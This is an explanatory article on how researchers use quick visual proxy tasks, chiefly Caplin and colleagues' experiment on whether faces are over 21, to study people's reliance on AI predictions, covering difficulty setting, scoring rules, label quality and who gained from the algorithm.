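# Quick visual tasks as stand-ins for high-stakes decisions with algorithms, and how their difficulty is set

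## Why high-stakes decisions are studied with quick visual tasks

Doctors, judges and loan officers now often see an algorithm's prediction before making the final decision themselves. Researchers in economics, psychology and computer science run experiments to find out when people follow these predictions, when they override them, and whether person and algorithm together do better than either alone. Many of these experiments give people who are not doctors or judges a perceptual task, which is a judgment made from what they see, usually within seconds, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving or how old a face looks. A simple task like this is called a proxy task when it stands in for a real decision that is too expensive, rare or risky to experiment on.

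In one experiment, radiologists looked at past patients' chest X-rays and estimated the probability that each showed a given finding, such as an opacity in the lung. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed the records of 227 radiologists who read cases this way, some with an AI model's probabilities beside the X-ray and some without. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which members of the public looked at photographs of faces and used a slider to give the probability that each person was over 21. An AI's probability appeared beside some of the photographs. Participants needed no training, had at most a minute per face, and finished in about 25 minutes.

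In both experiments, each record contains a person's probability, an algorithm's probability, and an answer to score them against. Martin could therefore compute the same measures for radiologists that Caplin and colleagues had computed for the public. But an X-ray record costs much more to collect, and its correct answer is much less certain.

### What stands in the way in clinics and courts

Radiologists' time is expensive, and each radiologist supplies few comparable judgments. In the largest of the chest X-ray designs, which *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reuses, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases. These were split across four conditions, with and without the AI and with and without the patient's clinical history, so each radiologist read only 15 cases per condition. Radiologists read far more scans in their regular work, but each sees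 different patients, so one with a worse record may have had harder cases.

The correct answer is also hard to establish in high-stakes decisions. Every face in the age task has a recorded age, but an X-ray has no such label. Martin therefore scored the radiologists against the average probability given by five expert radiologists, so a radiologist who disagreed with the panel was counted as wrong even if the panel was mistaken. In bail decisions, nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have returned to court.

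Experiments on real decisions can also harm people. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) points out that, unlike a drug, an algorithm is given to the physician, while the outcome that matters is the patient's. Testing how physicians respond to bad advice during real care would mean showing them bad advice while they treat patients. Using old X-rays avoids this risk, but the physicians' readings no longer affect anyone's care.

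Caplin and colleagues chose faces with these obstacles in mind. The task is fast and takes little effort, so they could collect about 117,000 judgments from 732 participants, who each saw 160 photographs. It needs no expertise and has a ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the participants and the algorithm. The experimenters could choose at random who saw the algorithm, so that differences between the groups would not reflect who likes using such tools. They could also make the task harder or easier, because it is harder to tell which side of 21 someone is on when their age is close to it.

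Being able to set the difficulty matters because participants' accuracy affects what the experiment can show. If everyone were right 99% of the time, the algorithm's advice would add nothing and every report would be near 0 or 100. If everyone were guessing, they would obviously do best to copy the algorithm, and the experiment would reveal little about their judgment. Caplin and colleagues aimed for a difficulty between the two, with the average participant less accurate than the algorithm and the best participant more accurate.

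A comparison between people and an algorithm can still be unfair when the task is quick. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend giving people and the algorithm the same cases, running pilots, and dropping items so hard that participants give up. They describe one claim that a classifier had beaten humans at labelling images, in which the human results came from a single annotator.

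### The terms

Ability is the share of cases a person gets right without the algorithm. Someone who classifies 56 of 80 faces correctly has an ability of 70%. Confidence is the probability a person gives to the answer they chose. A slider set to 80 means the person answered "over 21" with 80% confidence, and one set to 10 means they answered "not over 21" with 90% confidence.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. A calibrated person who is 90% sure is right nine times in ten. Caplin and colleagues measure it by the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, so a participant who is 80% confident on average and right 70% of the time is overconfident by ten percentage points. Averaging can hide poor calibration, because someone who is right 60% of the time when 90% sure, and 90% of the time when 60% sure, has no gap if the two cases are equally common. Caplin and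 colleagues reran their analysis with a measure that does not rely on the simple average and reached the same main findings.

Experimenters also say "calibrate" when they mean adjusting a task until people reach a planned accuracy, by choosing cases, adding visual noise or shortening the display. "Setting the difficulty" is a clearer name for this, because calibration properly describes how well beliefs, or an algorithm's stated probabilities, match actual outcomes. Either can be present without the other. For example, an experimenter might pick faces so that the average participant is right exactly 70% of the time, and those participants might still be 90% sure of their answers.

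Reliance is how far a person's final answer follows the algorithm. If a participant first puts the chance at 40%, sees the algorithm's 80% and settles on 60%, she has moved halfway towards the algorithm's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, separate this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and still have to follow it. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Agreement alone is weak evidence of reliance, because a person may have given the same answer without the advice. For that reason, participants in 20 of the 22 studies in their review answered both before and after seeing the advice.

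A result has external validity if it holds for other people, tasks, stakes and settings. If overconfident participants ignore good advice about faces, radiologists might still follow good advice, because they differ from the participants, because missing a tumour matters more than missing a bonus, or because they have information about the patient that the algorithm lacks.

### How many judgments it takes to tell two people apart

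A few judgments from each of many people are enough to show whether an algorithm helps on average. Caplin and colleagues wanted to know whom it helps. That requires measuring each person individually, which short tests do poorly.

Score every judgment 1 if right and 0 if wrong. For a person who is right with probability p, each score has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one, is the square root:

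SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

At p = 0.7, p(1 − p) is 0.21, so with 20 judgments the standard error is √(0.21/20) ≈ 0.10, or ten percentage points. The last column of the table gives the standard error of the difference between two such people, which is √2 times as large.

| Judgments per person | What the number corresponds to | One person's accuracy | Difference between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
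| 20 | One block of the age-guessing session | 10.2 points | 14.5 points |
| 28 | Median across 274 trials of algorithm assistance | 8.7 points | 12.2 points |
| 80 | The photographs used to measure ability in the age task | 5.1 points | 7.2 points |
| 160 | The whole age-guessing session | 3.6 points | 5.1 points |

If two people have true accuracies of 75% and 65%, a large difference, the weaker one will still match or beat the stronger roughly 30% of the time after 20 judgments each. After 160 judgments each, that falls to about 3%. Short tests also make calibration estimates noisy, because calibration is judged by the gap between confidence and measured accuracy. A perfectly calibrated person who is 70% sure of every answer will show a gap of ten points or more in nearly half of all 20-item tests, just by chance.

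Recruiting more people makes the group average more precise but leaves each person's score as noisy as before. The median of 28 decisions per person, from Wang and Baiocchi's review, includes both assisted and unassisted decisions, so the number available for measuring ability is often smaller. They also found that trials with more participants tend to collect fewer decisions from each.

Having many judgments from each person also lets researchers measure ability and improvement on separate answers. If the same answers are used for both, a person who happens to do badly looks less able and then appears to gain more from the algorithm. Martin notes that Caplin and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring traits on one set of photographs and outcomes on another. His own regressions had 30 to 60 patients per radiologist, so he had to leave out one case at a time instead. Each X-ray yields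 ratings of fifteen findings, but these overlap (one is simply whether the film is abnormal), so they carry less information than ratings of fifteen separate patients would.

### Isolating the mechanism, or removing the decision

The case for simple tasks is partly a matter of cost. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, recommended experiments with lay people on simplified tasks because the pool is larger, the expense lower, and the experimenter can control complexity. (They reserve "proxy tasks" for tests with no people in them at all, a different usage from the one here.)

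In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that to call a decision flawed, a researcher must work out what a rational person would have done with the same information. The outcome alone is not enough, since a person who takes an umbrella because of a forecast has not decided badly just because the day stayed dry. Working out the rational choice is possible only if participants know enough about how often each outcome occurs and how the experimenter will score them. The researcher can then start to separate failures to extract the relevant information from a display from bad choices made after extracting it. The instructions for a small artificial task can state the outcome frequencies and scoring rules, whereas nobody can write down everything a radiologist knows about a patient or exactly how bad each possible mistake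 would be. Even so, of 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, only 10 had given participants sufficient information in at least one condition.

A field study shows both the benefit and the limits of this control. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking. The rejection rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but an experimenter who knew the correct answers could count how many of the accepted flags were false. However, a half-hour session would have missed a change that took two years. Few experiments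 look even for short-run changes. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of their 274 trials examined whether the effect of assistance changes with repeated use.

Sceptics of proxy tasks think that simplifying a decision removes what is worth studying. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) raises this objection in its title. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already listed as an open problem which features a simple task must keep to preserve the essence of the real one. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 80 papers, with tasks ranging from predicting reoffending to counting jellybeans and prescribing medicine for aliens. Most studies dealt with high-stakes subjects such as justice and medicine, but experts seldom took part. Researchers often chose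 a task because a dataset was available, and few justified their choice.

Reviews from 2026 show that much of this persists, though how much depends on which studies they count. Raees and Papangelis examined 22 studies, 20 of which used lay people or crowd workers as participants. About 45% of the studies set tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise, and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. Half acknowledged the limitation. The sample was small, came largely from computing conferences, and included only studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed more broadly, covering 274 randomized trials in papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Medicine accounted for 54% of the trials, and general or abstract tasks for 23%. Even so, three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written or staged cases, and only 68 took place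 in a real working setting. An AI tool did the searching and screening for this review and a single human reviewer corrected its data, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the broad proportions.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists convenience samples, short artificial tasks and settings unlike those where the AI will be used among the main threats to external validity. The age-guessing experiment has all three. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026), which reviews 97 studies with crowd workers, adds that payment can replace the stakes of the decision as participants' main motive.

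A proxy task can still show that a mechanism exists. If overconfident people neglect good advice about faces, the same tendency is worth looking for in a hospital. But the size of the effect is hard to carry over, partly because the difficulty the experimenter chooses affects how much people rely on the algorithm. Lai and colleagues warn that people who find a task hard may rely more on the algorithm from the outset, so the results may not hold where people outperform the algorithm.

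## Guessing whether a face is over 21: the design and how its difficulty was set

The difficulty of the age-guessing experiment depends on which photographs participants see, so much of the design work went into choosing them. Caplin and colleagues reported the experiment in a working paper in October 2024. *Management Science* published the paper online a year later, as *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2025), and in print in 2026.

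### What participants did

Caplin and colleagues recruited 732 US residents through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI's estimates for half of the photographs. The other 239 never saw the estimates.

Each participant practised on four faces and then judged 160 more, in eight blocks of 20 with a chance to rest between blocks. The slider had no starting position, because a marker already at 50 might have pulled answers towards the middle. Participants knew that half the people in the photographs were over 21, so 50 was the best answer for anyone who could tell nothing from a face. They could not return to an earlier face and received no feedback.

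Participants received no feedback. If they had, someone who kept getting faces wrong would probably have become less confident during the session, and her early answers would no longer have been representative of her later ones. But without feedback, participants could not learn when the AI was wrong, whereas people who use an algorithm at work for months may learn this.

Treated participants saw the AI's estimates in blocks 2, 3, 5 and 8, but not in blocks 1, 4, 6 and 7. Caplin and colleagues chose this order so that tiredness would affect the assisted and unassisted halves about equally. The block numbers in each half add up to 18, so a steady decline in accuracy over the session would cancel out. The squares of the block numbers also have equal sums, so a decline that sped up at a constant rate would cancel out too.

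The unassisted blocks are used to measure each person's ability and confidence, and the assisted blocks to measure the effect of the AI. The 239 untreated participants judged the same photographs in blocks 2, 3, 5 and 8 without help, so the effect is the difference between the two groups' accuracy on those photographs. One weakness is that treated participants did three of their four unassisted blocks after they had started seeing the AI's estimates. If the estimates taught them something about faces or lowered their confidence, the measures of their ability and confidence would partly reflect that.

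The two halves also needed photographs of similar difficulty. In the online appendix, Caplin and colleagues describe two ways of dividing them. For the first session, with 376 people, they sorted the photographs by true answer, then by the AI's estimate, and assigned them alternately to the two halves. For the second, with 356 people, they took neighbouring pairs from the same list and randomly assigned one photograph from each pair to each half. They then chose a split in which earlier test participants had shown similar accuracy and confidence on both halves.

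### A payment rule that rewards honest probabilities

Everyone who finished received $5 and could win another $5 based on the probabilities they reported. The experimenters used the binarized scoring rule to decide who won. Hossain and Okui designed this rule in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013) so that people have the best chance of winning when they report what they actually believe.

The computer picks one of the participant's 160 answers at random and computes its error, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the person was over 21, 0 if not). It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays the bonus if that number is larger than the error. Suppose a participant answers 70%. If the person was over 21, the error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and the participant has a 91% chance of the bonus. If the person was under 21, the error is 0.7² = 0.49, and the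 chance is 51%.

If she really believes 70%, her overall chance of winning is 0.7 × 91% + 0.3 × 51% = 79%. Had she exaggerated and answered 100%, it would have been 70%. Had she played safe and answered 50%, it would have been 75%. In general, for someone who believes p and reports r,

chance of winning = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The last term is the penalty for misreporting, and it disappears only when r equals p.

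The prize is a fixed sum so that participants' attitudes to risk do not affect their answers. If the experimenters had paid more for smaller errors, a cautious participant might have stayed near 50 to avoid a very small payment. With a single prize, cautious and adventurous people both want the highest chance of winning it.

Participants do best under this rule by reporting their true confidence, but they lose little by being careless about the exact number. A participant who misstates every probability by ten percentage points lowers her chance at $5 by one percentage point, which is worth five cents. Misstating every probability by 20 points costs her 20 cents.

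Participants also never saw the formula before answering. Caplin and colleagues told them that truthful answers gave the best chance of the bonus, and few other details, because Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) had found that people report less truthfully when they have information about the rule's incentives, and that their false answers lean towards the middle. In an earlier version of that paper, *Belief Elicitation*, more than 40% of reports were wrong when participants had clear information on the incentives, and only 15% of participants consistently reported the truth.

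In the age-guessing task, Caplin and colleagues measure confidence directly from the slider, so answers that lean towards the middle understate it. Since most participants were overconfident, this would have hidden some overconfidence and could not have created it. Elaborate payment rules like this one may also be unnecessary. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which such rules did not always produce better data than simply asking people what they believed.

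### Why faces, and what changed from the X-rays

The task is quick, has known answers and adjustable difficulty, and needs no training because it comes from real life. Staff in American bars and liquor shops have to judge whether a customer looks over 21.

Caplin and colleagues adapted their design from the chest X-ray experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). In both experiments, the participants and the AI gave their judgements as probabilities, and participants were paid under the same scoring rule, which let some of the radiologists win $120. Caplin and colleagues replaced reading X-rays with judging whether a face is over 21, which anyone can do, and checked answers against a recorded age instead of an expert panel's opinion. They also included a group that never saw the AI's predictions, whereas every radiologist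 had worked both with and without them.

Caplin and colleagues give less attention to another change, the removal of contextual information. In half of the radiology conditions, radiologists could read the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw, and this gave them a good reason to override it. Age-guessing participants had only the photograph, which the AI also had, so they could beat it only by reading the face better. A possible exception is that many of the photographs show actors, and a participant who recognised one might have remembered the actor's rough age. None of the selection steps described in the paper removes famous faces.

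They also say they set the difficulty so that the AI would beat the average participant but not the best, "as in" the radiology experiment. But Agarwal and colleagues did not set the difficulty of that experiment to produce this result. They took past patients' X-rays from a hospital, excluded children and poor images, and found that the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. They describe no step that selected cases by how many radiologists got them right.

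### How well the ages are known

The photographs come from IMDB-WIKI, a collection of 523,051 celebrity images from Wikipedia and the film website IMDb. Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool built it with a program that collected each celebrity's date of birth and photographs, then calculated their age in each photograph from the year it was taken. In *IMDB-WIKI*, they warn that they cannot vouch for the ages, because some dates are wrong and many images are stills from films, which can take years to produce.

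*FP-Age* (2021), a later paper on estimating age from faces, traces wrong labels in the IMDb part to photographs with several people in them. The software tended to select large, front-facing, middle-aged faces from these photographs, so a young actor's age could be attached to an older co-star's face.

To guard against wrong labels, Caplin and colleagues removed photographs with more than one face and left a gap around the cut-off. Everyone in the "under 21" group had a recorded age of 16 to 19, and everyone in the "over 21" group had a recorded age of 23 to 26. A one-year error in a recorded age therefore cannot put someone in the wrong group. For a person recorded as 19 to be over 21, the record would have to be off by three years.

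Their later rule against very hard photographs probably also helped. If a 45-year-old's face were labelled "19", nearly everyone would answer "over 21" and be marked wrong, so the rule would exclude the photograph. But it would also exclude a photograph of a real 19-year-old who looks 45.

### An age model from 2015

The AI's estimates came from a neural network that Rothe and colleagues trained in 2015, nine years before the working paper. Caplin and colleagues call it the "Caffe" model, after the software used to train it. *Deep expectation of real and apparent age from a single image* (2016) describes how Rothe and colleagues took an existing 16-layer network that recognised everyday objects and trained it further on 260,282 faces from IMDB-WIKI. A version of their system won a 2015 competition, with 115 registered teams, to predict how old people look to others.

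For each face, the network outputs 101 numbers that add up to 1, one for each age from 0 to 100. Rothe and colleagues treated these as probabilities and used them to calculate a weighted average age. Caplin and colleagues instead added up the numbers for all ages above 21. If the sum was 0.7, participants saw an "AI Assistant guess" of 70%.

This sum would not necessarily be calibrated in the experiment. The network gives some probability to ages 20, 21 and 22, which Caplin and colleagues had excluded. Its probabilities also did not take into account that half of the people were over 21, which participants knew. To show participants a calibrated AI, Caplin and colleagues chose photographs on which the network's probabilities happened to match the outcomes.

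The photographs and the training images also come from the same collection, and the network had trained on about half of it. It may therefore have been trained on some of the faces in the experiment, labelled with their ages. Caplin and colleagues do not report checking for this. Any overlap would not affect the comparison between participants with and without the AI, but it would make the network look more accurate than it would be on new faces.

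### From 200 photographs to 160

Caplin and colleagues wanted participants' answers to spread as evenly as possible between 0 and 100, which leaves room for both people and the AI to contribute. They began with photographs from 2010 to 2014, so that the images would be sharp and the clothes familiar. After removing unclear photographs, they ran two pilot studies with 100 people each.

| Stage | Photographs at the start | Reasons for removal | Photographs left |
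|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot | 200 | 95% of people were right; fewer than 30% were right; or more than 30% answered below 1 or above 99 | 124 |
| Second pilot | 320 (the 124, plus 196 new ones) | More than 90% were right; or fewer than 20% were right | 227 |
| Final choice | 227 | Not needed for a set on which the AI's probabilities were calibrated | 160 |

The second pilot tightened the limit for easy photographs from 95% to 90% but loosened the limit for hard ones. A photograph that 25% of people got right would have failed under the first pilot's rules and passed under the second's. Caplin and colleagues describe the second pilot's rules as more restrictive, which is true only of the limit for easy photographs.

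The pilots gave only a rough measure of each photograph's difficulty because few people judged each one. In the first pilot, about 50 people saw each photograph. In the second, each person judged 100 faces, so each photograph got about 31 judgments if the judgments were spread evenly. With 31 judgments, a photograph that 85% of people would get right has about a 30% chance of scoring above 90% and being thrown out as too easy.

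None of these rules covers the gap in accuracy between people and the AI, and Caplin and colleagues don't say how large it should be. They tried to achieve the ordering mainly through the choice of ages, and they did achieve it in the main experiment. Unassisted participants were right about 65.5% of the time on the photographs in the assisted blocks. Based on counts in the appendix, the AI was right about 76% of the time on those photographs, which placed it in the top 6% of people working alone. The AI in the radiology experiment ranked lower.

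The top of the ranking is also partly luck. About 14 of the 239 untreated participants (6%) matched or beat the AI. If all 239 had been equally good, with a true accuracy of 65.5%, about six would still have done so by chance over 80 photographs. The top score will also usually be higher in a larger group.

### How other photographs could change the ordering

A simple model shows how the gap between a face's age and 21 affects the comparison between people and the algorithm. It assumes that a typical person's guesses at age have random errors with a standard deviation of eight years, and that the algorithm's have a standard deviation of five. Both are right on average, and both answer "over 21" whenever their guess is above 21. For a face d years from the cut-off, the chance of a correct answer is Φ(d/σ), where σ is the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. These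 values of σ are invented, but they give accuracies close to the real ones at a distance of 3.5 years, which is the average in the experiment if each age is equally common.

| Distance from 21 | Typical person | Algorithm | Algorithm's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 52% | 54% | 1.5 points |
| 3.5 years | 67% | 76% | 9 points |
| 8 years | 84% | 95% | 10 points |
| 16 years | 98% | 99.9% | 2 points |

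The algorithm is better at every distance, but its lead is close to zero when the faces are very hard or very easy. In the last row, where participants distinguish five-year-olds from 37-year-olds, a typical person has about a one-in-six chance of getting all 80 photographs right. Many participants would then match or beat the algorithm without being better at judging age.

The algorithm can also become less accurate than people if its guesses tend to be too high or too low. In *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs*, AI systems made smaller errors than people overall, but underestimated the ages of middle-aged and old adults by more than people did. *Biases in human perception of facial age* found that AI accuracy fell further than human accuracy on older adults' faces. For example, the task might be to judge whether faces are over 60, with an algorithm that guesses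 six years too young on average and people who guess two years too young. With the same random errors as before, and faces 3.5 years either side of 60, the algorithm would be right 64% of the time and people 66%.

The age model's error varies from one image collection to another. On police photographs, Rothe and colleagues report an average error of 2.68 years, compared with 6.30 for human workers. On FG-NET, a small and varied set of photographs of 82 people, the model's error was 3.09 years and the workers' was 4.70. Without the extra training on IMDB-WIKI, the model's error on FG-NET was 4.63 years, almost the same as the workers'. Before each test, the model had also trained on other images from the same collection, which gave it an advantage it may not have had on the 160 faces.

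Choosing photographs by how well people do on them can itself increase the algorithm's lead over people. For example, suppose people are right on 75% of 100 photographs and the algorithm on 78%. On 30 that are easy for people, they are right 95% of the time and the algorithm 88%. If the experimenter removes those 30, accuracy on the rest is 66% for people and 74% for the algorithm, so the algorithm's lead grows from three points to more than seven. Removing photographs that most people get wrong has the opposite effect. The published figures do not show which effect was larger in the pilots.

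People and the AI partly found the same faces easy. Unassisted participants were right 70% of the time on photographs the AI judged correctly and 53% of the time on those it got wrong. The effect would be weaker if people and the AI had found exactly the same faces easy.

None of this undermines the comparison between participants with and without the AI, because both groups judged the same faces. But the experiment provides no evidence that a 2015 age model is better than most people at judging age in general. Researchers would have to compare the model with people again for another age range, a newer model or photographs of ordinary people.

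### What participants knew about the AI

After the first block, Caplin and colleagues told treated participants that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best, and that its probabilities were calibrated. They offered an optional explanation of "calibrated".

Because every participant got the same description of the AI, they had less reason to disagree about how good it was. Without that description, someone who ignored the AI might have been overconfident about her own skill, or might have assumed that software is bad at judging faces. Sharing it made it more likely that differences in how people used the AI came from their beliefs about themselves, which Caplin and colleagues wanted to study.

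But the ordering alone is not enough for a participant to decide what to do. Even if she knows that she is right 70% of the time, she can't tell whether the AI is better than she is without knowing either its accuracy or her own rank among participants, and she has neither. The statement about calibration is more useful. If the AI's probabilities are calibrated, its 90% estimates are right nine times in ten, and she can compare that with her own confidence about the same face. Over many faces, she could also work out the AI's accuracy, because a calibrated algorithm's accuracy equals its average confidence. This depends on her knowing what "calibrated" means, however, and the explanation was optional.

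The description of the ordering was also true but vague. "Better than the average person" could describe an algorithm that beats 55% of people, but this one beat about 94%. A participant who was better than three quarters of the others could reasonably have concluded from the description that she was about as good as the AI, when the AI was more accurate. An overconfident participant could have counted herself among the best, who were excluded from the claim that the AI was better. The vague wording may therefore have made overconfidence matter more than a plain figure for the AI's accuracy would have.

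Outside the laboratory, people often have no such description, or have one from a company selling the product. Agarwal and colleagues showed the radiologists the AI's results on particular conditions, a comparison with radiologists from earlier research, and 50 example X-rays with the AI's output. The radiologists could therefore form their own impression of the AI, while the age-guessing participants mostly had to rely on the experimenters' description.

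Every treated participant in the age-guessing experiment received the same description, so its effect cannot be separated from the effect of the AI's estimates. The design of *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) can separate the two. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the unknown link between the AI's advice and the truth.) Participants answer the same over-21 question, see a prediction of "over" or "under" from an AI developed at the same Zurich university as the 2015 model, and can then revise their answer. In one version of the instructions, they also learn that the AI is right about 76% of the time, which is better than most people but worse than the very best. Comparing participants who read this with those who did not shows how much the information itself changes their reliance on the AI.

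## Who gained from the algorithm in the age-guessing experiment

Participants working alone classified 65.5% of the photographs correctly, and the AI about 76%. Participants who saw the AI's estimates classified about 72.4% correctly, 6.9 percentage points more than those working alone, but 68% of them would have done better by copying the AI's answer on every photograph. Assisted participants rarely copied the AI, putting the slider within a point of its estimate on 6% of photographs, compared with 2% for people who could not see the estimate.

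Some people gained much more than others. Caplin and colleagues had predicted that, among people of equal ability, those with better-calibrated confidence would gain more. To test this, they scored each participant's ability and calibration using the 80 photographs that everyone judged without the AI.

### Scoring one participant by hand

Let B be the probability a participant gives that someone is over 21, and let S be the truth (1 for over 21, 0 for under). For each photograph,

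R = 1 if |B − S| < 0.5, R = 0.5 if B = 0.5, and R = 0 otherwise

K = max(B, 1 − B)

R is the mark for the answer, with half a point for a slider at exactly 50. K is the participant's confidence in the answer. Averaged over the photographs, these give the scores:

ability: A = mean of R

net confidence: N = mean of K − mean of R

calibration: C = −|N|

The minus sign makes a higher calibration score better, with 0 the best possible. Here is an invented participant who judges six photographs:

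| Slider | True group | R | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | over 21 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 30 | under 21 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 80 | under 21 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50 | under 21 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60 | over 21 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | over 21 | 0 | 0.9 |

Her ability is 3.5/6, or 58%, and her average confidence is 4.4/6, or 73%. She is overconfident by 15 points, so her calibration score is −15. Someone who was right 73% of the time and 58% confident would be underconfident by 15 points and get the same score.

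Of the participants working alone, 79.5% were overconfident. Across the whole group, confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Average confidence was about 76%, close to the AI's accuracy.

### How the gain varied with ability and calibration

Caplin and colleagues related these scores to accuracy on the other 80 photographs with a regression:

Y = α₀ + α₁A + α₂C + β₀T + β₁(A × T) + β₂(C × T) + ε

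Y is a participant's accuracy on those photographs, and T is 1 for people who saw the AI's estimates and 0 for the rest. A and C are the participant's ability and calibration, in standard deviations from the average, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The α terms describe how accuracy varies with ability and calibration among people without the AI. β₀ is the gain from the AI for someone with average ability and calibration. β₁ is the change in that gain for each additional standard deviation of ability, and β₂ is the change for each additional standard deviation of calibration.

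The estimated gain, in percentage points, was

6.16 − 2.16A + 1.35C

A participant one standard deviation above average in ability therefore gained 2.16 points less than an average participant with the same calibration. One standard deviation of better calibration added 1.35 points, about a fifth of the average gain. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.3 to −1.0 for ability and from 0.3 to 2.4 for calibration. The formula gives these gains for people one standard deviation above or below average:

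| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7.0 points | 9.7 points |
| High ability | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

Well-calibrated people of low ability were less common than the table might suggest, because the less able participants also tended to be worse calibrated.

The larger gain for less able people follows almost arithmetically from the AI's greater accuracy. If everyone used the AI's answer on a random 61% of photographs and their own on the rest, each person would gain 61% of the difference between the AI's accuracy and their own. For someone of average ability, that is about six points, close to the actual gain. The gain would also fall by 0.61 points for every extra point of ability. In the data it fell by about 0.4 points, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out 0.61. Any advice that is better than nearly everyone's own judgment will help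 the weakest most if people follow it equally often.

The average gain is 6.9 points as a simple difference between the groups, but 6.3 once the regression includes ability. The published coefficients imply that people with access to the AI were about 1.4 points more accurate than the others on photographs they judged without it. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 60 random assignments. If it was chance, 6.3 is the better estimate of the AI's effect, but 6.9 is better if participants learned something about faces from the AI's estimates, which they saw before giving most of their unaided answers.

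### Where the AI was right and where it was wrong

In the online appendix, Caplin and colleagues split the answers by whether the AI was right about the photograph. It was right for 44,536 of the 58,413 answers (76.2%) and wrong for the other 13,877.

| | AI right (61 photographs) | AI wrong (19 photographs) | All 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70% | 53% | 66% |
| Person with the AI | 84% | 36% | 72% |
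| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 76% |
| Right whenever either is right | 100% | 53% | 89% |

The figures for people are estimates for someone of average ability and confidence. With the AI, such a person got about eight more photographs right among those where its answer was correct, and about three fewer among those where it was wrong. Following the AI when it was wrong was not necessarily a mistake, because a calibrated algorithm that gives 65% is wrong about a third of the time and participants could not tell when.

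The bottom row is a ceiling. It describes a pair who always knew whom to trust, and so went wrong only when both the person and the AI were wrong:

76.2% + 23.8% × 53% ≈ 89%

The gap between the 72% that assisted people reached and the possible 89% overstates how much potential went unused. The question has two possible answers, so a coin flip would also be right on half of the photographs the AI got wrong, and a perfect judge choosing between the coin and the AI would reach 88%. People were right on 53% of the photographs the AI got wrong, which suggests they knew little about those faces. Most of the difference between the AI's 76% and the possible 89% therefore consists of lucky guesses that nobody could have identified in advance.

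*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used harder and more varied questions and did not reach a similar ceiling. It compared people with the language model GPT-5-mini on questions about long documents, factual claims and deception, among other subjects. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on another 8.9% of questions, so always picking the right answer when either had it would give 77.8%. Choosing between the two answers by stated confidence reached only 69.3%, largely because the model's stated confidence was about as high when it was wrong as when it was right.

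In the age task, when the AI was right, it raised accuracy by 2.5 points less for participants who were one standard deviation more overconfident, presumably because they kept more of their own wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, it lowered their accuracy by 1.9 points less, but that estimate is too noisy to distinguish from zero. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, keeping one's own answer reduced accuracy overall.

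### How many people were really better than the AI

About 6% of the people working alone matched or beat the AI, some of them by luck. Caplin and colleagues do not estimate how many people would beat the AI over very many similar photographs, but their published figures are enough for a rough estimate.

The average accuracy of the 239 people without the AI has a standard error of 0.48 points. Multiplying by √239 gives the spread of their individual scores, a standard deviation of about 7.4 points. Chance alone would produce part of this. For someone who is right 65.5% of the time, the standard error over 80 photographs is

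√(0.655 × 0.345 / 80) ≈ 5.3 points

The variance of the scores is the variance of true ability plus the variance due to chance, so the standard deviation of true ability is about

√(7.4² − 5.3²) ≈ 5.2 points

The AI was 10.8 points more accurate than the average person, or about 2.1 of these standard deviations. If true ability follows a normal distribution, about 2% of people, or around five in a group of 239, would be more accurate than the AI. In the experiment, 14 people matched or beat it.

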